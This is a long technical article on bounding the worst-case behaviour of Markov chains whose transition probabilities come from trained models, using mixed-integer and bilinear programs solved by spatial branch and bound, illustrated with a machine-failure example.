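A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and in the most common design passes on y = max(0, z). This is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It has two cases, off (y = 0) and on (y = z), so one 0/1 variable δ is enough. If z always lies between −2 and 3, four inequalities describe the unit:

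| Constraint | With δ = 0 | With δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ z | y ≥ z | y ≥ z |
| y ≤ 3δ | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ 3 |
| y ≤ z + 2(1 − δ) | y ≤ z + 2 | y ≤ z |
| Together | y = 0, z from −2 to 0 | y = z, z from 0 to 3 |

The numbers 3 and 2 come from the range of z, and a range that is correct but wider than necessary makes the problem harder. To obtain bounds quickly, a solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but with δ = 0.4 the inequalities allow y to be as high as 1.2. If the modeller knew only that z lies between −20 and 30, the same step would allow y to be as high as 12. The solver has to eliminate this slack by fixing more variables at 0 or 1.

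A range that is too narrow is worse. If z can in fact reach 4, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ 3δ cannot both hold, so every input that produces z = 4 disappears from the problem without warning.

The simplest way to get valid ranges is to push the limits on x through the network layer by layer, using the worst case for each weight. This ignores how the units' values depend on each other. For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their sum is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, but adding their separate upper limits gives 2. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of overestimate typically grows exponentially with the number of layers. The alternative is to solve two small optimisation problems per unit, one for the smallest z and one for the largest.

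Tight ranges also remove variables. If z lies between 0.5 and 3, the unit is always on, so y = z and δ is unnecessary. If the unit is always off, y = 0 and both variables can be removed. A smaller feature set X makes both cases more common, so a bound for patients over 65 can be easier to compute than one for all adults.

Training also affects the count. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that penalising large weights makes more units stable, while dropout, a technique that builds redundancy into a network, can make the later optimisation harder. The paper also simplifies networks after training, by shifting the constants of units that are almost always on or off and merging units that behave alike. On a chemical process design problem, this cut computing time by 40% to 50%, with results within 1% of the reference.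 Simplification changes the function, though, so a bound computed for the simplified network doesn't carry over to the original without a bound on the difference between the two.

### Sets of inputs

Maaz and Chan require X to be a finite union of polyhedra, which are sets that linear inequalities describe. Their example of patients under 18 or over 65 needs one 0/1 variable. If age is a whole number from 0 to 100,

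age ≤ 17 + 83δ and age ≥ 66δ.

When δ = 0, the age lies between 0 and 17, and when δ = 1, it lies between 66 and 100. Solving the problem separately for each age group and taking the larger maximum gives the same answer.

A yes-or-no feature is a 0/1 variable, and a feature with several categories becomes several 0/1 variables that sum to 1. Linear inequalities between features can rule out impossible combinations, such as a patient who has smoked for more years than she has lived. Curved sets aren't allowed, so the modeller must replace a ball or an ellipsoid, such as "all patients within a given distance of the average patient", with a polyhedron that contains it.

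### When the output is a probability

A logistic regression computes a linear score s and returns 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which always lies between 0 and 1. A classifier with several classes usually computes one score per class and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Both functions curve smoothly, so no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce them exactly.

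Verifiers of classifiers can often avoid the problem. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a classifier as assigning an input to the class with the highest output. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so comparing scores is enough to prove that the label stays the same. With two classes, even a threshold on the probability translates into a threshold on the score.

For a Markov chain, however, the probability itself is an entry of P. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a machine keeps running for another step. If its scores for "yes" and "no" are 2 and 0, the probability of stopping is 0.119 and the machine lasts 8.4 steps on average. If the scores are 5 and 0, the label is still "yes", but the probability of stopping is 0.0067 and the machine lasts 149 steps on average.

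For these functions, Maaz and Chan use Gurobi's nonlinear routines, which they describe as essentially dynamic piecewise linear approximations. There are two ways to approximate a curve with straight lines, and only one gives a valid bound.

The older method replaces the curve with a fixed piecewise-linear approximation before the search begins. According to the gurobi-machinelearning documentation, older versions of Gurobi did this for the logistic function with a default error of up to 0.01 (1%), a hundred times a regulator's limit of 0.01%. A fixed approximation can also eliminate valid solutions. Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints* gives the example of y = 2x − 1 and y = x², which meet only at x = 1. If the approximation of y = x² has corners at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, its value at x = 1 is 1.01 instead of 1, and the solver wrongly reports that there is no solution.

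The newer method encloses the curve between straight lines above and below it. The true point always lies inside the enclosure, so an upper bound computed from the enclosure is valid from the start and only becomes tighter. For scores between 0 and 2, the logistic curve bends downwards, and the straight line joining its end points runs below it by at most 0.041. Splitting the range at 1 and drawing a line for each half reduces this gap to about 0.012, and the solver keeps splitting where the gap matters. Gurobi added this method in version 11.0, made it the default in 12.0, and deprecated the type of constraint that allowed the fixed line in 13.0. markovml, the package that accompanies Maaz and Chan's paper, requires version 12.0.0, in which the newer method is the default.

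Even so, the bound holds only up to numerical tolerance. Gurobi's *Constraints* notes that the solver satisfies constraints only approximately, to within a millionth by default. The error can grow when the solver breaks a formula into steps. In Gurobi's extreme example, a fraction whose true value is 99.90 comes out as 100.00 even though every step is within the tolerance.

Softmax is also a fraction, and it is sensitive to the solver's tolerance when all scores are very negative. If two scores are both −15, each exponential is about 0.0000003, which is smaller than the tolerance, so the solver could accept almost any probability where the correct one is 0.5. Subtracting the largest score from all of them avoids this without changing the result. Long-lasting chains are sensitive too. If a machine stops with probability 0.00001 per step, an error of one millionth in that probability changes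 its expected lifetime by about a tenth.

gurobi-machinelearning has a function, get_error, that compares the solver's output values with the trained model's actual predictions. Running it at the witness catches an overstated maximum. An understated one is harder to detect, because the inputs that exceed it don't appear in the solution. It is therefore sensible to leave a margin between the bound and the limit.

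Researchers who verify neural networks have developed other enclosures. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives curved lower and upper bounds that are tighter than earlier linear ones, and applies them to the uncertainty estimates of groups of networks, where the probabilities themselves also matter.

### What markovml accepts

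Maaz and Chan (2025), in *markovml*, present the package as the first to verify Markov chains and machine-learning models together. It reads models from scikit-learn and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries, and encodes them as follows:

| Model | Source | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, ridge and lasso regression | scikit-learn | One equation |
| Logistic regression | scikit-learn | Linear score, then logistic function |
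| Decision trees and random forests, for regression or classification | scikit-learn | 0/1 variables for the leaves |
| Neural networks for regression | scikit-learn, PyTorch | 0/1 variables for the ReLU units |
| Neural networks for classification | scikit-learn, PyTorch | The same, then softmax |
| If-then rules such as "if age >= 65 then 0.8" | Written by the user | 0/1 variables for the rules |

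PyTorch networks must be plain sequences of linear and ReLU layers, with an optional softmax at the end. The if-then rules are meant for published tables, such as death rates by age group. Classification trees and forests need no softmax because each leaf already stores the class probabilities as constants.

markovml's list partly overlaps with that of gurobi-machinelearning, which markovml uses for several encodings. Gurobi's *Supported Regression models* also includes gradient-boosted trees from XGBoost and LightGBM, which markovml's list lacks. But Gurobi's *Introduction* excludes every classifier except two-class logistic regression, and Maaz and Chan wrote the softmax encoding themselves.

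With the calls from the example in the *markovml* repository, the machine looks like this:

```python
from markovml.markovml import MarkovReward

mrp = MarkovReward(n_states=4, n_features=1)
mrp.set_pi([1, 0, 0, 0])         # start in Working
mrp.set_r([1, 0.5, 0, 0])

mrp.add_ml_model(wear_model)     # trained regression for a
mrp.add_ml_model(failure_model)  # trained regression for b
a = mrp.ml_outputs[0][0]
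b = mrp.ml_outputs[1][0]

mrp.set_P([[0.9 - a, a, 0.1, 0],
           [0, 0.8 - b, 0.2, b],
           [0, 0, 1, 0],
           [0, 0, 0, 1]])

mrp.add_feature_constraint(mrp.features[0] >= 0)
mrp.add_feature_constraint(mrp.features[0] <= 1)
mrp.optimize(sense="max")        # largest discounted reward
```

The package adds the constraints that make P a valid transition matrix. Users can add their own linear inequalities, for example to keep the probabilities in a particular order.

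### Inputs that the constraints remove

These extra constraints can have the side effect of excluding some inputs. The problem requires every entry of P to lie between 0 and 1, and the variable x determines θ and therefore P. If the model returns a probability outside that range at some input, the solver has to exclude that input because it can't adjust the probability.

Suppose a linear regression for the Worn machine's failure probability gives b = 0.1 + x, where x is the load. At full load it predicts 1.1. The probability of staying Worn is 0.8 − b, which must not be negative, so the constraints exclude every load above 0.7. The solver then reports a largest failure probability of 0.605, at a load of 0.7, and proves it optimal. The proof is correct for loads up to 0.7, but the user asked about loads up to 1, and the excluded loads have the highest predicted risk.

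Software running such a model would probably cap the prediction at 0.8. At full load the machine would then fail with probability 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64, above the reported maximum.

Assumptions about order have the same effect. Reliability engineers and health economists often assume an increasing failure rate, which means roughly that a system in a worse state is more likely to deteriorate further. For the original machine, with b = 0.3 − 0.2x, a simple version is b ≥ a. This holds only for loads up to 0.4, so adding it removes the other 60% of X. The largest failure probability stays at 0.360, because the worst load, 0.396, is just below that limit. But the smallest rises from 0.267 to 0.300, and the shortest expected time in service rises from 4.54 steps to 4.76.

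Such a constraint is useful with interval chains because it narrows down unknown probabilities, but a trained model determines every probability once x is fixed. If the model's predictions break the assumed order at some load, either the model or the assumption is wrong there, and the operator will still run machines at that load.

If the learned model breaks a constraint at some inputs, the solver excludes those inputs without reporting it. Only when the model breaks a constraint at every input does the solver report that the problem has no solution. Each constraint should therefore be tested before it is imposed, by maximising its violation over X with only the learned model in the problem. Maaz and Chan's method begins by computing the range of every learned output over X, which would reveal a maximum of 1.1. Checking outputs separately can still miss violations that involve several of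 them. For example, two logistic regressions, one for failure and one for retirement, each return a valid probability, but at some input these could be 0.7 and 0.6, leaving −0.3 for staying in service. The test must therefore cover whole rows as well as single outputs.

If the test finds violations, the modeller can retrain the model or encode how the deployed software handles impossible predictions. For example, capping b at 0.8 takes a single ReLU unit, since b = 0.8 − max(0, 0.7 − x) equals 0.1 + x up to a load of 0.7 and stays at 0.8 beyond it. This keeps all loads in the problem, and the solver finds the maximum of 0.64.

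## The worst case as a bilinear program

The constraints so far relate the features to the learned parameters, and the learned parameters to the transition probabilities. The remaining constraints relate the transition probabilities to the quantity we want to bound. For a fixed chain, they form a linear system, such as v = λPv + r for discounted reward.

State elimination solves the system first, which can produce a very large formula. Maaz and Chan leave the system unsolved. They make each entry of v a variable, next to x, θ and P, and impose the equation as a constraint. For discounted reward, the program is to maximise or minimise π·v subject to

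- v = λPv + r
- θ = f(x), where f stands for the learned models
- π, P and r are affine in θ
- π and every row of P sum to 1, and all their entries lie between 0 and 1
- x lies in X

Here π is the starting distribution, and π·v is the average of v weighted by π. The first line multiplies probabilities by values, and both are now unknown. With n states there can be n² such products, and the objective adds n more if a learned model also predicts the starting state. The problem is a bilinear program because fixing one factor in each product makes it linear.

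Each x determines θ, θ determines P and r, and the equation then has exactly one solution v. The program therefore contains one point for every input in X, and its maximum is the true maximum over X. If the equation had several solutions at some input, the program would maximize over all of them, and its maximum could exceed the true one. Adding a separate unknown for Retired to the reachability program would allow several solutions in this way.

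Maaz and Chan avoid this by restricting the other two programs to the transient states. They replace P with Q, drop λ, and replace r with R1 for reachability or with a column of ones for hitting time. The starting distribution then covers only the transient states and may sum to less than 1. If the chain can start inside the target, the modeller has to add the probability of starting there to the reachability result.

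### The program for the machine

Let v₁ be the value for Working and v₂ the value for Worn. The largest failure probability of a machine that starts in Working is the maximum of v₁ subject to

- v₁ = (0.9 − a)·v₁ + a·v₂
- v₂ = (0.8 − b)·v₂ + b
- a = 0.1 + 0.3x
- b = 0.3 − 0.2x
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

All probabilities in this example stay between 0 and 1 at every load, so the program needs no constraints to enforce this. Multiplying out the first two lines gives three products of unknowns: a·v₁ and a·v₂ for Working, and b·v₂ for Worn. The last term of the second line is just b, because a failed machine has the fixed value 1.

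The other two quantities have the same three products and different constants:

| Quantity | Equation for Working | Equation for Worn | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until Retired or Failed | v₁ = (0.9 − a)·v₁ + a·v₂ + 1 | v₂ = (0.8 − b)·v₂ + 1 | 4.54, at load 0.73 | 6.00, at load 0 |
| Discounted reward, λ = 0.9 | v₁ = 0.9·[(0.9 − a)·v₁ + a·v₂] + 1 | v₂ = 0.9·(0.8 − b)·v₂ + 0.5 | 2.70, at load 1 | 3.86, at load 0 |

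Strictly speaking, the reward program has two more unknowns, for Retired and Failed, but both equal 0 because their equations have the form v₃ = 0.9·v₃.

The machine's expected time in service is shortest at a load of 0.73. As the load rises from 0 to 1, the expected time in Working falls from 5 steps to 2, but the expected time a machine lasts once it becomes Worn rises from 2 steps to 3.33. Above 0.73, raising the load adds more time in Worn than it removes from Working. The reward still falls all the way to full load, because a step in Worn earns half as much as a step in Working and comes later, so it is discounted more heavily.

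Interval chains, whose rows vary independently, give wider ranges: 3.60 to 6.67 steps and a reward of 2.41 to 4.01.

The products make the program hard to solve. The failure program has the solution v₁ = 0.300 and v₂ = 0.600 at load 0, and v₁ = 0.267 and v₂ = 0.333 at load 1. The point halfway between them has a load of 0.5, v₁ = 0.283 and v₂ = 0.467, but it violates the constraints because the correct values at that load are 0.357 and 0.500. In a linear program, every point between two valid points is also valid, so a solver that can no longer improve its solution by small steps has found the best one. In a bilinear program, the solver may have stopped at a worse solution, so it needs another way to prove that it has found the maximum.

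### Threshold questions

To check a limit instead of finding the maximum, Maaz and Chan remove the objective and add the constraint

W_min ≤ π·v ≤ W_max,

where either limit may be infinite. The solver then looks for any input that satisfies all the constraints.

Suppose the limit on the machine's failure probability is 0.4. Adding the constraint v₁ ≥ 0.4 tests whether any load reaches this limit. If the solver finds a solution, its load is a counterexample, as easy to check as any other witness. If there is no solution, the failure probability is below 0.4 at every load, because the original constraints have one solution for each load.

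That happens here because the machine's maximum is 0.360. If the limit were 0.35, every load between 0.217 and 0.591 would be a counterexample, and the solver could return any of them.

The constraint has to describe a violation of the limit. If an engineer entered v₁ ≤ 0.35 instead, the solver might return a load of 0, where the failure probability is 0.300, but that would show only that this one load is acceptable.

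Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that checking any combination of linear conditions on a neural network's outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not", reduces to checking whether one output of a slightly larger network can reach 0. For "and", they use the fact that −max(0, −y) − max(0, −z) is at least 0 only if y and z are both at least 0.

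A bilinear program can include conditions on two quantities as constraints. Suppose an operator wants to know whether any load gives both a failure probability of at least 0.35 and an expected time in service of at most 4.6 steps. The program needs the equations for both quantities, which contain six products in total. Loads between 0.552 and 0.591 meet both conditions. Computing the two extremes separately would miss these loads, because the failure probability is highest at a load of 0.396 and the expected time in service is shortest at 0.733.

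The solver's tolerance matters when the limit is very low. If each equation in v = Qv + R1 is off by up to δ, v can be off by δ times the expected number of steps in the transient states. The machine stays in service for at most six steps, so a tolerance of one millionth is harmless. With the same tolerance, the error for a system that lasts 100 steps can reach 0.0001, as large as a regulator's limit of 0.01%. Measuring v in units of 0.01% instead of 1 reduces this error by a factor of 10,000.

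### When the products disappear

Whether the program is truly bilinear depends on which of π, P and r vary with x. Maaz and Chan list the cases:

| Fixed | Objective π·v | Equation for v |
|---|---|---|
| π | linear | bilinear |
| P | bilinear | linear |
| r | bilinear | bilinear |
| π and P | linear | linear |
| π and r | linear | bilinear |
| P and r | linear | drops out, since v is constant |

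The machine belongs in the fifth row, because it always starts in Working and its rewards are constants.

The last row is the simplest case. P and r are both fixed, so one linear system gives v, and only the starting distribution depends on x. Suppose a company buys used machines, runs them all at a load of 0.5, and has a model that predicts from an inspection the probability p that a machine is still in Working. The failure probability is then 0.357p + 0.5(1 − p), which is linear in p. The remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program over the learned model alone, and the number of states hardly affects how hard it is to solve.

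With π and P fixed, the objective is also a fixed weighted sum, this time of the rewards. The weight on each state's reward is the discounted expected number of visits to that state. For a machine that starts in Working at a load of 0.5, the total reward is 2.41 times the reward in Working plus 1.18 times the reward in Worn.

Some products vanish even if P varies, because the value in them is constant. If b were fixed at 0.2, for example, the value of Worn would be 0.5 at every load, and a·v₁ would be the only product left. In general, a state's value is constant if its row and reward, and those of every state reachable from it, do not depend on x.

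Decision trees are another special case. A tree's output is a sum of constants times 0/1 variables, such as a = 0.12δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ + 0.3δ₃ + 0.4δ₄, so a·v₁ splits into four products of the form δ·v₁. Linear inequalities can express each of these exactly. If v₁ lies between 0 and M, a new variable w equals δ·v₁ whenever

0 ≤ w ≤ M·δ and v₁ − M·(1 − δ) ≤ w ≤ v₁.

These constraints force w = 0 when δ = 0 and w = v₁ when δ = 1. For failure probabilities, M is 1. A chain whose varying probabilities all come from trees or random forests therefore leads to a mixed-integer linear program without bilinear terms, though a large forest adds many variables. For one or two small trees, it is simpler to solve one fixed chain for each combination of leaves that some input can reach.

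### The condition on the rows of Q

Maaz and Chan's condition that every row of Q sums to less than 1 becomes a constraint in the programs for reachability and hitting time, and this constraint also limits how large v can be. Solvers can't enforce a strict inequality, so markovml requires each sum to be at most 1 − 10⁻⁶. From every transient state, the chain must therefore have at least a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the transient set in the next step.

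Many ordinary chains don't meet this requirement. Suppose the machine can no longer retire. A Working machine becomes Worn with probability a and otherwise stays Working, and a Worn machine fails with probability b and otherwise stays Worn. The expected time to failure is 1/a + 1/b, which is 13.3 steps at zero load and no higher at any other load. But a Working machine can't fail in one step, so its row in Q sums to 1 and the program has no solution at any load.

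If the user is looking for the maximum, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, so the mistake is easy to notice. It's harder to notice when the user asks whether a value can reach a threshold, because infeasibility would normally prove that it can't. For example, if an engineer wants to know whether the expected time to failure can reach 10 steps, the solver finds no solution, which appears to prove that it can't, although it can reach 13.3. It's sensible to check that the program has a solution without the threshold, but this won't reveal the mistake if the constraint removes only some of the inputs.

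The constraint also tends to remove the inputs with the longest lifetimes. If one step is a day, a probability of one in a million per step corresponds to a lifetime of about 2,700 years, and the constraint does no harm. If one step is a millisecond, as it may be in a model of a communication protocol, the same probability corresponds to a lifetime of less than 17 minutes.

The standard condition is weaker, requiring only that every transient state have a path of some length out of the transient set. Absorbing chains meet it by definition, and in a finite chain it is equivalent to I − Q being invertible. For hitting time, the chain must reach the target itself with probability 1, and Maaz and Chan's definition assumes no more than that.

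Whether an input meets this condition depends only on which transition probabilities are zero. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, call parameter values graph-preserving if every transition in the chain keeps a positive probability. If all values are graph-preserving, checking the paths once is enough. For the machine without retirement, a and b are both at least 0.1 at every load, so the machine always fails eventually.

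The check is harder if transitions can have probability zero. Junges and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some parameter values let a chain miss its target with positive probability, though this takes polynomial time for a fixed number of parameters. Their basic chains have transition probabilities p, 1 − p or a constant, so it only matters whether each parameter is 0, 1 or in between. Ten parameters give at most 59,049 combinations to check.

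Logistic regression can't remove a transition because it never returns exactly 0 or 1, but a decision tree can. If none of the training machines in a leaf failed, the leaf may return a failure probability of 0. The expected time to failure is then infinite for every input in that leaf, unless the machine can also reach failure by another path.

Once the weaker condition holds over all of X, the modeller can drop the constraint on the row sums and give the solver an upper limit on v from another source. The modeller can also use the discounted program, which places no condition on the rows. With a reward of 1 for each step before failure and λ = 0.9999, the machine without retirement has a value of 13.32 at zero load, compared with 13.33 undiscounted. Discounting always makes the time slightly too short, so the discounted value is not an upper bound without a correction.

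### How hard the problem is in the worst case

The bilinear program has no guarantee comparable to the cubic running time for a fixed chain, and the difficulty has three separate sources.

The first is the learned model. Isac and colleagues define verification of a neural network as deciding whether some input and its output satisfy a given property. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed input can be checked quickly, but every known algorithm for finding one, or proving that none exists, can take exponential time.

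Even a very small chain has this difficulty. Suppose a machine either fails in its first step, with a probability θ that a ReLU network predicts, or retires. Deciding whether its failure probability can reach 0.4 is then the same problem as deciding whether the network's output can. An encoding can therefore at best make typical networks manageable, and a proof that no counterexample exists may be extremely long.

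The second source is the chain, which multiplies probabilities along each path and adds them over all paths, so a chain without loops computes a polynomial in its parameters. Junges and colleagues give an example with two paths to the target, whose total probability is xy + 1 − x. They prove that deciding whether some parameter values make the probability of reaching a target at least, or at most, a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are called ETR-complete, after the existential theory of the reals. They can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists this one as ETR-complete even for chains without loops and a limit of 1/2. For a strict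 limit ("above" instead of "at least"), Junges and colleagues prove only that the problem is NP-hard.

A parametric chain of this kind is a special case of Maaz and Chan's problem, in which the learned model returns its inputs unchanged. The worst case can therefore be hard to compute even when every learned model is a linear regression. For any fixed number of parameters, though, the problem takes polynomial time. With linear regressions on three features, a chain with many more states remains manageable in theory, but each additional feature that can vary raises the degree of the polynomial. An analyst can reduce the number of varying features by fixing some of them, for example by bounding the cost for women of one age at a time.

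NP and ETR differ in how a counterexample can be written down. The machine's worst load, about 0.396, is irrational. If the limit equals the exact maximum, only that load reaches it, so no finite list of digits can serve as the counterexample.

Exponentials are the third source, which enter through logistic regression, softmax and smooth activation functions. In the 1950s, Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Isac and colleagues prove that this question is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can verify every network whose activation functions are ReLU, the sigmoid (the logistic function), tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU.

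One direction of the proof is short. The constraint y = σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, becomes (eᶻ + 1)·y = eᶻ, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks. The other direction has to build multiplication out of activation functions, because a network only multiplies by fixed weights. For any number u between 0 and 1,

ln u = σ⁻¹(u) − 2·tanh⁻¹(u) + ln(1 + u),

and each term on the right comes from one of the activation functions. Logarithms then turn products into sums.

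The second direction needs the logarithmic variant of ReLU, which is uncommon and isn't among the functions that markovml accepts. The first direction is the relevant one for chains with logistic or softmax outputs. If Tarski's problem is decidable, so is the question of whether a chain can break a limit, even when the constraints include the products of probabilities and values.

Tarski's problem, whether the theory of the real exponential field is decidable, was still open in 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*, reach the same conditional result by a different route. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) describes decidability as a conjecture.

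In practice, allowing a small error avoids the question. Isac and colleagues point out that finding a network's largest output to within a tolerance ε is NP-complete for sigmoids, just as it is for ReLUs. For chains, too, a tolerance matters only if the true maximum is very close to the limit. The machine's highest failure probability is 0.36012, so a tolerance could matter if the limit is 0.36. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 could return a load with a failure probability of 0.3595, which is within the limit, even though other loads exceed it.

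## How a solver proves a global maximum

Solvers usually prove the maximum of a bilinear program by spatial branch and bound, which Gurobi applies to Maaz and Chan's program. Throughout the search, the solver tracks the highest value found so far, which the maximum can't be lower than, and the proven bound, which no input's value can exceed. The difference between the two is the optimality gap.

The method works as follows:

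1. Replace each product of two variables with a new variable that only has to satisfy a few linear inequalities.
2. Solve the resulting linear problem. Its maximum is a proven bound.
3. Take the input from that solution, run the learned model on it and solve the chain. This gives a value that a real input attains.
4. If the bound is higher than the best value found, split the range of one variable in two and repeat the procedure on each part, where the inequalities are tighter.
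5. Discard every part whose bound is no higher than the best value found.
6. Stop when the highest bound among the remaining parts is close enough to the best value.

The second step works because every real input also satisfies the inequalities. The linear problem therefore includes all the real inputs, along with points that no input produces, so its maximum is at least as high as the maximum over the real inputs.

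### Four inequalities for a product

Suppose w = a·v, where a lies between l and u, and v lies between L and U. Then a − l, u − a, v − L and U − v are all at least 0, and so is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out the four products that pair an a-factor with a v-factor, and writing w for a·v, gives four linear inequalities, which Garth McCormick published in 1976:

| Product that is at least 0 | Inequality for w |
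|---|---|
| (a − l)(v − L) | w ≥ L·a + l·v − l·L |
| (u − a)(U − v) | w ≥ U·a + u·v − u·U |
| (a − l)(U − v) | w ≤ U·a + l·v − l·U |
| (u − a)(v − L) | w ≤ L·a + u·v − u·L |

The last two can overstate the product, by exactly (a − l)(U − v) and (u − a)(v − L) respectively. Only the smaller of these errors counts, because w has to satisfy both inequalities. Multiplied together, the two errors contain the factor (a − l)(u − a), which is at most (u − l)²/4, and the factor (v − L)(U − v), which is at most (U − L)²/4. The smaller error is therefore at most

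(u − l)(U − L)/4,

and it reaches this size when a and v are both in the middle of their ranges. The same argument limits how far the first two inequalities can understate the product.

For the machine, a lies between 0.1 and 0.4. If we know only that v₂, the failure probability of a Worn machine, lies between 0 and 1, the error in a·v₂ can reach 0.3 · 1/4 = 0.075. The interval chain narrows v₂ to between 0.333 and 0.6, which cuts the maximum error to 0.02. Repeated visits to a state increase the effect of this error on the final answer. In the equation for Working, the error is divided by a + 0.1, so at a = 0.25 an error of 0.02 changes v₁ by up to 0.057.

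### The machine, part by part

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ stand for the machine's three products a·v₁, a·v₂ and b·v₂. The equations for Working and Worn then become

0.1·v₁ + w₁ = w₂ and 0.2·v₂ + w₃ = b.

The first bound can be derived by hand, assuming only that both values lie between 0 and 1. The second inequality in the table gives w₃ ≥ b + 0.3v₂ − 0.3, so 0.5v₂ ≤ 0.3 and v₂ is at most 0.6. The same inequality gives w₁ ≥ a + 0.4v₁ − 0.4, and the third gives w₂ ≤ a + 0.1v₂ − 0.1. Subtracting one from the other cancels a and gives 0.5v₁ ≤ 0.1v₂ + 0.3 ≤ 0.36. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.72 at every load. This bound is valid but much looser than the 0.480 that the interval chain gives.

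Starting instead from the interval chain's ranges for v₁ and v₂, and recomputing those ranges for each part, the search develops like this:

| Loads | Proven bound | Load in the linear solution | True value there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.433 | 0.625 | 0.346 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.278 | 0.356 | split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.362 | 0.616 | 0.347 | split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.25 | 0.354 | discard |
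| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.382 | 0.360 | keep |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.357 | 0.5 | 0.357 | discard |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.328 | 0.75 | 0.328 | discard |

After the solver has solved seven linear problems, only the loads from 0.25 to 0.5 are left. The maximum lies between 0.360 and 0.368, and another round of splitting lowers the upper bound to 0.362.

For loads from 0.25 to 0.5, parameter lifting gave a bound of 0.397. The linear problem gives a tighter bound because a and b remain tied to the same x. Halving a part also cuts the linear problem's error to about a quarter, because the ranges of both factors in each product halve, while the interval bound's excess falls only to half.

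The machine is an easy case because one split of x narrows a, b, v₁ and v₂ together. In a chain with dozens of varying probabilities, a split may narrow only one factor in a few products. The search must also fix the 0/1 variables that describe trees and ReLU units. The number of parts can grow exponentially, which is how the problem's worst-case hardness appears in practice.

### If the run stops early

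A solver that runs out of time still returns both numbers. The proven bound remains valid, because it is the highest bound among the parts not yet discarded, and every input lies either in one of those or in a part that the solver has already ruled out. The best input found is a real input, but its value is only a lower estimate of the maximum. (For a minimum, the roles are reversed.)

Suppose the machine's run stops after the seven problems above. A limit of 0.40 holds, and the first three problems were enough to prove it. A limit of 0.36 fails, because the load of 0.382 has a failure probability of 0.36007. A limit of 0.365 is undecided, because it lies between the best value found and the proven upper bound. An engineer who looked only at the best value found, 0.360, would wrongly conclude that the run had proved the 0.365 limit.

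If the program only checks whether any load reaches the limit, an interrupted run may return neither a counterexample nor a proof. Maximising instead gives at least partial information, because the user can compare the proven bound with the limit. The user can also stop the run as soon as the bound falls below the limit.

### What the tolerances allow

In theory, spatial branch and bound proves that a maximum is global, but solvers use floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits, accept slightly violated constraints, and stop before the gap is exactly zero. Maaz and Chan call their method formal verification and rely on Gurobi for global optimality, so their guarantee is subject to Gurobi's rounding errors and tolerances.

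The gap is the least serious of these problems. Gurobi's default is a relative gap of 0.0001, which for the machine is an absolute gap of about 0.00004. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the open-source solver SCIP that count a nonlinear problem as solved at the same relative gap or at an absolute gap of one millionth, which is 1% of a failure-rate limit of 0.01%. Neither gap does any harm if the user compares the limit with the proven bound instead of the best value found.

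Gurobi's tolerance of one millionth on constraints can matter much more. Consider a system that retires with probability 0.01 per step and fails with probability 0.000001 per step. It runs for about 100 steps, so its overall failure probability is about 0.01%. Because the tolerance is as large as the failure probability per step, a solver could accept a value of 0.000002 per step and return a maximum of 0.02%. Measuring v in smaller units doesn't help because the error is in the transition probability. The modeller has to rescale that as well, for example by counting failures per million steps.

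For discounted reward, small errors in the equations can cause large errors in the value when λ is close to 1. Each row of the inverse of I − λP sums to 1/(1 − λ), so if every equation in v = λPv + r is off by δ, the value can be off by δ/(1 − λ). The factor 1/(1 − λ) is only 33 for the λ of 0.97 that Maaz and Chan use in their experiments. But if a health model takes daily steps and discounts by 3% a year, λ is about 0.99992 and the factor is about 12,000. If costs are in millions of dollars, a tolerance of one millionth allows an error of one dollar a day, which can add up to 12,000 dollars per patient.

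A constraint tolerance only adds feasible points, so on its own it can only raise the maximum. This can cause a false alarm but not a false guarantee. A false guarantee arises when rounding makes the solver understate the upper bound on part of the search region, or wrongly treat that part as infeasible, and so discard the worst input.

### Wrong answers on record

Linear programs are a good place to look for such errors, because spatial branch and bound solves one for every part. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested ten solvers on Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with added choices. A linear program can compute the highest and lowest reachability probabilities of such a process.

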